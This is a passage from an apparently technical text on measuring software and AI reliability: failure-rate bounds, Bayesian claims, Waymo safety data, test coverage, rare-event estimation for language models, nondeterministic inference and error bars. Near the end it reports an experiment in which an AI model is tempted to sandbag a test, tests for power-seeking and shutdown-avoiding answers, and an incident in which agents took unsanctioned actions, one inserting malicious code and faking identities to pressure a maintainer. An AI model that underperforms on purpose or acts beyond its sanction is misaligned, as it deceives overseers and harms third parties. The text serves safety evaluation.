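Tests can also affect each other through state the software keeps. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a customer who has records of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to claim high reliability. The system's behaviour at any moment may depend on everything that has happened since it started up, so each whole run, from start-up to shut-down, counts as one test, and the records contain far fewer tests than hours. Many reactor protection systems avoid this problem by returning to the same starting state after each use. For the company's agent, testers can restore the files and mailboxes after every task,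 but in real use the agent will work with files it changed the day before. The randomness in a language model's output is less of an obstacle. If each test uses fresh random choices, p is the failure probability averaged over those choices as well as the inputs.

Random mistakes by the oracle weaken the bound in proportion. An oracle that detects each failure with probability one half doubles the bound to 6/n. If the oracle always misses one kind of failure, such as a plausible-sounding false statement, the tests provide no evidence of how often that kind occurs.

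A model update breaks the assumption that the system is unchanged, so the count of tests without failure restarts at zero. The developer can run the same 10,000 tests on the new model, which takes little work if a program judges the answers. But if the developer used those tests to train or correct the model, passing them no longer shows how it will do on new queries. An update may also change the operational profile, because people bring harder tasks to a more capable model.

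An adversary chooses inputs because they cause failures, so the test inputs no longer match the operational profile. Failures also stop being independent, because one successful attack leads to many more when the attacker repeats or publishes the prompt.

### What earlier beliefs add

The rule of three ignores everything an engineer knows about a system apart from its test results. Bayesian statistics can take other knowledge into account by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating these probabilities as results arrive. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an engineer who has no prior knowledge. One way to represent this is to treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀), the probability that a system with that rate would have survived so long. Averaging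 the chance of surviving a further t hours over all the rates gives

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For a 95% chance, it would need to have run for 19,000 hours without failure. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failure.

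An engineer with strong prior beliefs can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who wants an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000, essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

Such beliefs often rest on the quality of the development process. The aviation guidance DO-178B took this approach, setting no numerical limits for software errors because no method of estimating them gave enough confidence. But a good process is weaker evidence than it seems. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its previous uses, an engineer with no other knowledge should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in 12 chance that the next system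 will not be reliable enough. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone has measured the old systems' reliability.

Engineers may still be able to build extremely reliable software. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* points to recent airliners, whose safety records have supported the earlier claims about them, though those records became available only after the aircraft entered service. The paper also mentions the loss of Ariane 5, whose engineers were no less competent. Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

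### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts find it difficult to give a probability for every possible failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask for a single statement and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005. In the worst case consistent with this statement, the system has a 99% chance of failing at exactly that rate and a 1% chance of failing every time. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then

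0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495,

or about one in 95. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% of doubt.

After 50 successful demands, the probability of failure on the next demand falls to at most 0.000573, or about one in 1,700. A system that always fails would not have passed any of the 50, so the worst remaining possibility is that the 1% of doubt concerns a system that fails about once in 50 demands and passed them all by luck. An engineer who had only the 50 test results and used the formula for development methods would put the probability at one in 52.

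The improvement depends on the expert's 99% confidence, which needs its own justification. Also, no number of successes can take the guaranteed figure below the expert's original 0.0005. Bishop and colleagues found that this limit can be avoided if the expert gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults at all. Enough successful demands will then bring that probability as close to certainty as anyone likes. They think experts can judge the chance of having no faults more comfortably than a tiny failure rate. A simple program with a proof may plausibly have none, whereas an expert who knows that a complex program contains mistakes has little basis for saying how rarely they will cause a failure.

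### A complex system with a simple backup

The safety system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor has a primary part that relies on about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler secondary part built in hardware. According to Bishop and colleagues, the primary part was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this claim, but they accepted one in 1,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that the weaker claim was enough, partly because they could rely more on the secondary part. After the reactor was licensed, tests that represented real demands supported the one in 1,000 claim with high confidence.

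Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later worked out how to combine evidence about such a pair. They multiply the probability that the complex part fails on a given demand by the probability that the simple part is imperfect, meaning that it contains any fault. Multiplying the two parts' failure rates would require the parts to fail independently, which is as doubtful here as for several versions of one program. Whether the simple part is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next, so demands that are hard for both parts create no correlation. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby also assume that an imperfect simple part fails every time it is needed.

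An assessor's judgements about the two parts can still be wrong for the same reason, for example if both teams misunderstood a requirement. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* therefore includes a separate probability C that a common cause defeats both. If P_A is the assessor's probability that the complex part fails on a demand, and P_B is the probability that the backup is imperfect, the system fails with a probability of at most

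C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

The chapter takes a limit of 10^−5 for C from the British nuclear industry. With C at that limit and both other probabilities at one in 1,000, the result is about 1.1 × 10^−5, or one failure in 91,000 demands. Testing alone would need about 270,000 demands without a failure to support the same figure with 95% confidence. About nine tenths of the risk comes from C, so improving either part would barely reduce it.

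The company could use the same argument for its agent and the small program that checks payments. Suppose the agent requests a forbidden payment in one task out of 1,000, and the company has good reason to put the chance of any mistake in the checking program at one in 1,000. The product is one in a million, before allowing for common causes. If an attacker can make the agent request forbidden payments at will, P_A rises to 1 and the product rises to one in 1,000, so the company is relying only on its confidence in the checking program.

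### Self-driving cars and 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12 years to cover that distance.

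Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has now nearly covered this distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) links to a September report giving a total of 271 million miles. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. A fair comparison has to count this death, because the human rate also includes deaths that were somebody else's fault.

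With one death in 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, and any other death would raise it. Even with no deaths, the bound would be 1.11, just above the human figure from 2016. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than human drivers in this respect, but the mileage does not yet prove that they are safer by the 2016 standard. With exactly one death, proving that would take about 435 million miles.

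The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common. Waymo claims 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,030 for human drivers. Chance could plausibly change a count of 185 by around 15%, so it cannot explain a difference this large.

Those are the company's own figures, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, reached a similar conclusion. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds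 that the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

The assumptions of statistical testing matter here too. Deciding which crashes count requires an oracle, because self-driving companies must report bumps that ordinary drivers would ignore. The institute's researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough to compare. Waymo's cars and human drivers also have different operational profiles. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the cars in the study did not use highways. Waymo has since driven on freeways, but paused that service in May 2026 to improve how its cars deal with construction sites. Its good record on city streets could not show how the cars would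 handle those sites. A strict assessor would also start counting the miles again after each change to the software.

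## How can testing find rare failures?

Tests that imitate ordinary use mostly repeat what a system already does well. If a failure happens once in a million runs, a team that runs 10,000 such tests has a 99% chance of missing it. Testers can instead choose inputs to look for rare failures, and some methods also estimate how often those failures would happen in ordinary use.

### Coverage of code and of neurons

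Testers can choose tests that run parts of a program nobody has run yet. Branch coverage is complete when every decision in the program has come out both true and false. Suppose the program that checks the company agent's payments should block a payment if the amount is large and the recipient is new, or if the account is frozen, but the programmer types "or" where the rule has "and". Two tests, a large payment to a new recipient and a small payment to a familiar one, complete the branch coverage without revealing the mistake, because the program still correctly blocks the first and allows the second.

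Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which DO-178C requires for the most critical aircraft software, is stricter. For each condition in a decision, testers must show that changing it alone can change the outcome. To show this for the amount, they have to try a large payment to a familiar recipient, which the program wrongly blocks. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests. Neither measure detects missing code. If the programmer forgets to handle frozen accounts, the tests can reach full coverage without trying one.

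In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for code coverage, because a single input can run all of a neural network's code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose value rises above a threshold in at least one test. They reasoned that an inactive neuron might hide a mistake, as an untested branch of code might.

But a test can activate every node and still miss the fault, as with the three-node function that has a narrow spike at x = 0.55. At x = 1 its nodes hold 451, 450 and 449, so one test gives full neuron coverage, but the output is 451 − 2 × 450 + 449 = 0. The spike depends on which nodes are active together, and neuron coverage does not measure this.

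Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified programs that generate adversarial examples to make them also try to activate more nodes. Tests with higher coverage detected fewer defects, used less natural images and produced wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes. In the same year, Shenao Yan and colleagues found that tests generated to raise coverage exposed fewer defects than tests generated by following the network's gradients, which show how each input value affects the output. Zhou Yang and colleagues confirmed this in 2022 with a larger network and sharper images. These experiments mostly concern image classifiers and altered images, so they do not rule out a better measure. In 2025, *Science of Safe AI* still listed the lack of adequate coverage metrics as a weakness of testing.

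### Testing without knowing the right answer

A well-chosen input reveals a failure only if the tester can tell that the output is wrong. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, avoids part of this problem by comparing the outputs for related inputs. If a tester reflects an ACAS Xu encounter from left to right, including the previous advice, a weak left turn should become a weak right turn. Two left turns would break this rule, and the tester can see that without knowing which turn is correct.

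Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun described a more serious case in 2019. They tested the obstacle detection of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, by adding random laser reflections outside the area where the car looks for obstacles. These reflections should not have affected detection inside the area, but the software sometimes stopped detecting obstacles there.

If a system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. A system can also obey the rule and be wrong every time. For instance, a network that always gives "clear of conflict" passes the reflection test. The rule itself may have exceptions, especially for language, where a tester who rewords a request can accidentally change its meaning.

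### Falsification as a search

Falsification turns the specification into a score and searches for an input that makes the score negative. For two aircraft, the score can be the smallest distance between them during a simulated flight, minus 500 feet. Suppose one encounter scores 6,000 feet, and turning the intruder's initial heading by one degree lowers the score to 5,400. An optimiser will then try turning the heading further. A pass/fail test would return "pass" for both flights, so the optimiser couldn't tell which change brought the aircraft closer to a failure.

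The search can get stuck at an encounter that every small change makes safer, even though a collision exists elsewhere, so engineers restart it from many different encounters. The score can also skew the search. If a specification limits both a distance in feet and an angle in degrees, and the score is the smaller of the two margins, the angle will nearly always determine the score, and the search will do little to reduce the distance margin.

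An unrestricted search tends to find absurd collisions, such as ones where a pilot deliberately flies at the other aircraft. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues addressed this with a method called adaptive stress testing, which they applied to a prototype of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. Their search rewarded simulated flights both for ending in a near collision and for being probable, so it looked for the most likely way to fail.

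Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimisation can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss important ones if it varies the wrong part of the input or settles on a poor solution. A successful falsifier proves that the hazard is reachable in the simulation, but its success rate does not measure how often the system will fail in service.

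### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate by plain sampling, a tester runs the system n times and counts failures. With a failure probability of p, the expected count is np, and chance typically changes it by about √(np). The relative error is therefore about

1/√(np).

A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs.

Importance sampling draws test inputs from a distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are more common than in real use. Each run gets a weight equal to its input's probability in real use divided by that input's probability under the proposal. The estimated probability of failure in real use is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

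Suppose one flight in 10,000 meets a severe gust, and an autopilot fails in one out of 100 such flights and in no others. The failure probability is then one in a million per flight. If a tester simulates a gust in half of the flights, one run in 200 fails. To correct for the extra gusts, the tester gives each gusty flight a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000. The estimated failure probability is 1/200 × 1/5,000, which is again one in a million. The tester needs about 20,000 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million if gusts are simulated at their real frequency.

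A better proposal would sample mostly the gusts that cause failures. If half of the runs fail and all the failed runs have equal weights, each weight must be two in a million, and about 100 runs are enough. If every run failed with the same weight, one run would give the exact answer, since its weight would equal p. But constructing that proposal requires knowing which inputs fail and their total probability, which the tester is trying to find out.

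The method can fail badly when the proposal neglects a kind of failure. Suppose ice also causes failures in one in a million flights, all without gusts, so the true probability is two in a million. If the tester leaves ice out of the simulation, no number of runs will correct the estimate of one in a million. If the tester includes ice at its natural frequency, the method is correct on average, but 20,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of containing an ice failure. In the other 99% of cases, the tester reports about half the true risk with an apparent error of 10%. In the 1%, a single ice failure with a weight of about 2 makes the estimate roughly 50 times too high.

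### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. A tester simulates 1,000 encounters between aircraft, keeps the 100 in which the aircraft come closest, and makes slightly changed copies of them, accepting only copies that are at least as dangerous. Once there are 1,000 encounters again, the tester keeps the most dangerous tenth and repeats the process. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes how to calculate the estimated probability of failure, which is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. Six stages that each keep one in ten give an estimate of one in a million.

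If the runs within each stage were independent, a relative error of about 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all. Copies of the same encounter resemble each other, so the runs are not independent and more would be needed.

Unlike importance sampling, splitting does not need a proposal distribution in advance, but it needs a score that measures progress towards the failure. A useful score would have been hard to define for the Therac-25 accident at Yakima. The program skipped its safety check on every 256th pass, and the beam and turntable became no more dangerous as that pass approached. The score would have had to include the pass counter, and a tester who knew to include it would already have suspected the fault.

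### Forecasting the worst query to a language model

A language model adds a second source of chance, because the same query can produce different answers. Jones and colleagues measure this with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a fixed query produces a given behaviour. A query that has produced 100 refusals may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour. Some later query may have a much higher elicitation probability, and the researchers try to forecast how high.

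They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share S of queries scoring above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S = aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p for the worst query by a constant. The table below uses a constant of 2 as an example. Its first two rows could come from a test with 1,000 queries, and the last two are forecasts.

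| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | about 1 in 490 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | about 1 in 150 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | about 1 in 12 |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but the elicitation probabilities show that the worst query is quickly becoming dangerous.

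For their main test, the researchers asked a language model without safety training to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both models before safety training. To save compute, they mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, since a language model calculates a probability for every token, but it misses other sentences that contain the same information.

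When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider tests of the worst query, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

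The researchers also forecast how many queries would have an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, and the probability of at least one harmful answer if each query were run once. The table shows their average forecasting errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, ten highest scores | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
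| Share of queries above a chosen level | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Probability of at least one harmful answer | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

A few very large misses can raise the first of these averages to 47 even when most forecasts are within a factor of ten. The last quantity can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million elicitation probability together have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

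Two further experiments tested behaviour closer to what developers care about. In the first, researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. Forecasts of when the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half were right 75% of the time. The second experiment varied the standing instructions that a company gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the worst probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the more useful cases, where no test instruction had raised the probability above one half. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does with real tools.

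A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is still useful as a warning that testing has missed something, but it is much weaker support for a claim that a model is safe. The ten highest scores vary from one test set to another, and the theory provides no way to tell whether they are extreme enough for the straight line to hold. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, with queries from the same source, whereas an attacker who learns from earlier refusals will send queries from outside that source. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the measurements after release, when the developer can revise the forecast as real queries arrive.

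### Rare answers to a single query

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes a lot of compute because it requires sampling the query many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a test can miss if it samples only one answer per query. They gave five small public models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training, and used a second model to judge the answers.

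| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model picks the likeliest token each time | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. Detecting rarer harms requires a more accurate judge, and the researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

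To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers use importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They make the copy unsafe by computing the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then adding it to the copy's activations as it writes. Both models give a probability for every token, so the researchers can weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. To keep these weights from varying too much, they mix the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

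This method gave estimates close to those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples have only a 5% chance of including any failure. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial models.

The researchers then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, rewording one request about demeaning people because of their gender raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The lower estimate is uncertain because 10,000 plain samples are too few to check it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the same request and 14% for a reworded version. The model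 assigns some probability to every sequence of tokens, so the estimate was zero only because the unsafe copy produced no answers that counted as harmful.

The measured queries can also help predict the worst result among queries that haven't been measured. Using 30% of the reworded requests, Angell and colleagues closely predicted how likely the remaining 70% were to include one above a given level of risk. But they split the requests at random, so most of the remaining requests closely resembled ones they had already measured. Requests on entirely new subjects would be a harder test.

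### Scoring the estimates

Developers need to know which estimates to trust. Parulekar and Liu compared four methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's first choice, using tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The correct answers were known because earlier researchers had run each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

A standard penalty for a wrong estimate is

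r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4, and one ten times too low costs 6.7. An estimate of zero costs infinity, which makes methods that sometimes return zero impossible to compare. Parulekar and Liu's version keeps the penalty for zero finite and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is.

That choice changed how the methods ranked. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their own splitting method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, a method that tends to overestimate rare events did better. The two importance-sampling methods often found no input that triggered the token, so they returned an estimate of zero. A developer deciding whether to release a model may prefer overestimates, but a team with too many alarms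 to investigate may not.

These models had only one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random tokens. The reference answers were also uncertain, since a probability of one in a billion came from about four observed cases. The splitting method works on the model's internal numbers, so it may count combinations of them that no text can produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its results as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

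### Why a lower bound on harm cannot certify safety

Sampling can give an upper bound on the probability of harm, as in the rule of three, but that bound holds only with a stated confidence and may be wrong. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates lower bounds that are certain for a fixed prompt and a fixed test for harm.

The method treats the possible answers as a tree, in which each branch adds one token. Suppose the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.01, the second has a probability of 0.001 after it, and the two together already count as harmful. If nothing that follows can make the answer harmless again, this branch contributes 0.00001 to the probability of harm. Adding up the harmful branches found so far gives a lower bound on the true probability, even if much of the tree remains unexplored. To find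 such branches quickly, the program prioritises those that are probable and that move the model's internal numbers in a direction typical of harmful answers. If these criteria guide the search poorly, the bound is less useful but still correct.

The researchers compared the tree search with sampling in four experiments, each limited to 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bounds were zero and its 95% upper bounds were between 0.04 and 0.28. The upper bounds were high because 1,000 tokens produced few complete answers, only about a dozen in the experiment with the longest answers. The tree search found harmful answers in every experiment, but its highest lower bound was about 1.3 in a million.

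For that prompt, the true probability could be 1.3 in a million or 10%, since both satisfy the lower bound. To certify the model, a developer has to show that the probability is below some acceptable level, but a lower bound can only show that the model exceeds that level. Developers can still use the harmful answers to correct the model.

In principle, the same tree also gives a guaranteed upper bound if the tester counts every unexplored branch as harmful. But the explored share of the probability shrinks with every token, as it does for LLMChecker. If the search keeps 90% of the probability at each of 128 tokens, the upper bound is 99.9999% even when every explored answer is harmless.

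### Each search needs a distribution and a definition

A rare-failure estimate applies only to the inputs from which it came, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. The paper applies splitting to answers that run far too long or repeat themselves, using models that can be reached only by sending prompts. Each prompt begins as a short list of random numbers, which a fixed procedure converts into tokens. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, and the program keeps those with the longest or most repetitive answers. If two stages each keep one prompt in ten, and the answers to 30 of the 100 prompts in the last population exceed the limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or three in 1,000.

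The method needed as few as 200 runs and worked on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it builds prompts from the vocabulary of another language model, and changing that model changed the estimated probabilities substantially. The prompts are also not a sample of what customers write. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the probabilities for comparing models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in use.

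A developer with many customers can start from realistic conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often new models would misbehave after release. These forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in production. The researchers fixed the predictions for their main analysis before looking at those rates, although they had updated their method after GPT-5.4 came out. The simulation also predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common, and did so better than a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before. Eshra and colleagues note that the simulation again produces too few cases when the behaviour is very rare.

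Every method here also needs someone to define the failure in advance, as a distance, a forbidden phrase, a broken relation or a judge's verdict. A search for harmful text will miss an agent that writes a polite message but sends a customer file to the wrong mailing list. A simulation of one agent will also miss any failure that requires several agents.

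## What can repeated experiments on an AI system show?

Once a search has found a failure, the developer needs a controlled experiment to learn what caused it and whether a proposed fix makes it rarer. Researchers run the system many times, change one thing, and run it many times again.

### Changing one thing at a time

As with other software, researchers can start every run of a language model from exactly the same state, with the same weights, the same prompt and the same documents in the agent's folder. They can also save the weights at different points in training and give each saved copy the same test.

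OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describe such an experiment in a post from March 2026. They used a quiz that tempts a model to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that a score above a threshold would block its release, and in the other that a score below the threshold would. They gave both versions to copies of o3, an OpenAI model, saved during one stretch of its training. Later copies wrote more about the test itself in their reasoning, but only in the version that rewarded a low score. The researchers changed only the incentive, so the incentive explains the difference.

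This conclusion needs many runs of each version, because a language model's answers vary even when nobody has changed anything.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The program that runs a language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives two tokens the scores s₁ and s₂, then at temperature T the first is

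e^((s₁ − s₂)/T)

times as likely as the second. A token that is twice as likely as its rival at T = 1 is four times as likely at T = 0.5 and about 1,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. At temperature 0 the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt ought to produce the same answer every time.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

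The cause is rounding, which makes a total depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server combines requests from many users into one batch, and the size of the batch determines how the processor divides up the sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can change the last digits of a user's token scores. When two tokens nearly tie, that can change which one the model picks, and therefore the text it continues from. Many programmers had assumed that the order varied because the parallel parts of a processor finish at unpredictable times. The researchers found that this timing plays no part when a language model writes an answer, since the same batch of requests produces identical numbers every time.

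The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the processor adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix makes the software slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, have since built on the method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

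If engineers can repeat a language model's computation exactly, they can replay its failure as they would a conventional program's. For an agent, they also have to reproduce its environment. If the agent reads a web page that has changed since the original run, repeating the same arithmetic will not reproduce that run.

### Error bars

Suppose the company tries its agent once on each of 400 tasks and it gets 90% of them right. Another 400 tasks of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the ordinary statistics of sampling to such tests. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score. If each answer is simply right or wrong, p is the score and n is the number of tasks, it is

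√(p(1 − p)/n).

Here that gives 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 87% to 93%.

The standard error formula assumes that questions are independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller's adjustment for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points in results from Anthropic's models. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions gave about the same precision as 1,000 independent ones. The same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that asks each of 250 questions in ten languages.

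Running each task several times reduces the variation that comes from the model's own randomness. If x is the agent's true success rate on a task, and it attempts each of n tasks K times, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/K)/n.

The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from the randomness of the answers. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so with K attempts per task the terms are 1/12 and 1/(6K). A second attempt at every task lowers the variance by a third and four attempts halve it, but no number of attempts lowers it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks halves the variance and takes the same number of runs as attempting each original task twice, so repeats make most sense when good tasks are hard to write.

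Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove randomness with less computation. If a model picks the right answer to a true-or-false question 60% of the time, it will always be right at temperature 0, and if it does so 40% of the time, it will always be wrong. In the same example, this triples the variance that comes from the choice of tasks, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also shift the average. If success rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67%, but at temperature 0 the model scores 75%. In a safety test, temperature 0 would also hide most of the rare harmful answers that Angell and colleagues found by sampling.

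To compare two models, Miller recommends giving both the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one. For example, version A of an agent might fail on 50 of 1,000 tasks and version B on 35. If the results are analysed as separate tests, the difference is 1.5 percentage points with a margin of error of 1.8, so chance could explain it. But if both versions failed on 30 of the same tasks, then only A failed on 20 and only B failed on five. Comparing the versions task by task removes the variation from tasks that are hard for both, which reduces the margin of error to 1.0, and chance is no longer a good explanation.

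These formulas become unreliable for small samples. If an agent passes all ten tests, the calculated standard error is zero, although by the rule of three its true failure rate could be well above zero. In 2025 Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova showed that the usual intervals are often much too narrow for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, and recommended other methods for these smaller evaluations.

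### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI had given the AI agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

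Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. The simple formula gives a 95% interval of 3% to 13%, and an exact calculation, which is better for so few events, gives about 4% to 15%. Either interval assumes that the runs are independent samples of the same thing, but they involved seven different models. One run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounts for the other 17. The breakdown by model is therefore:

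| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

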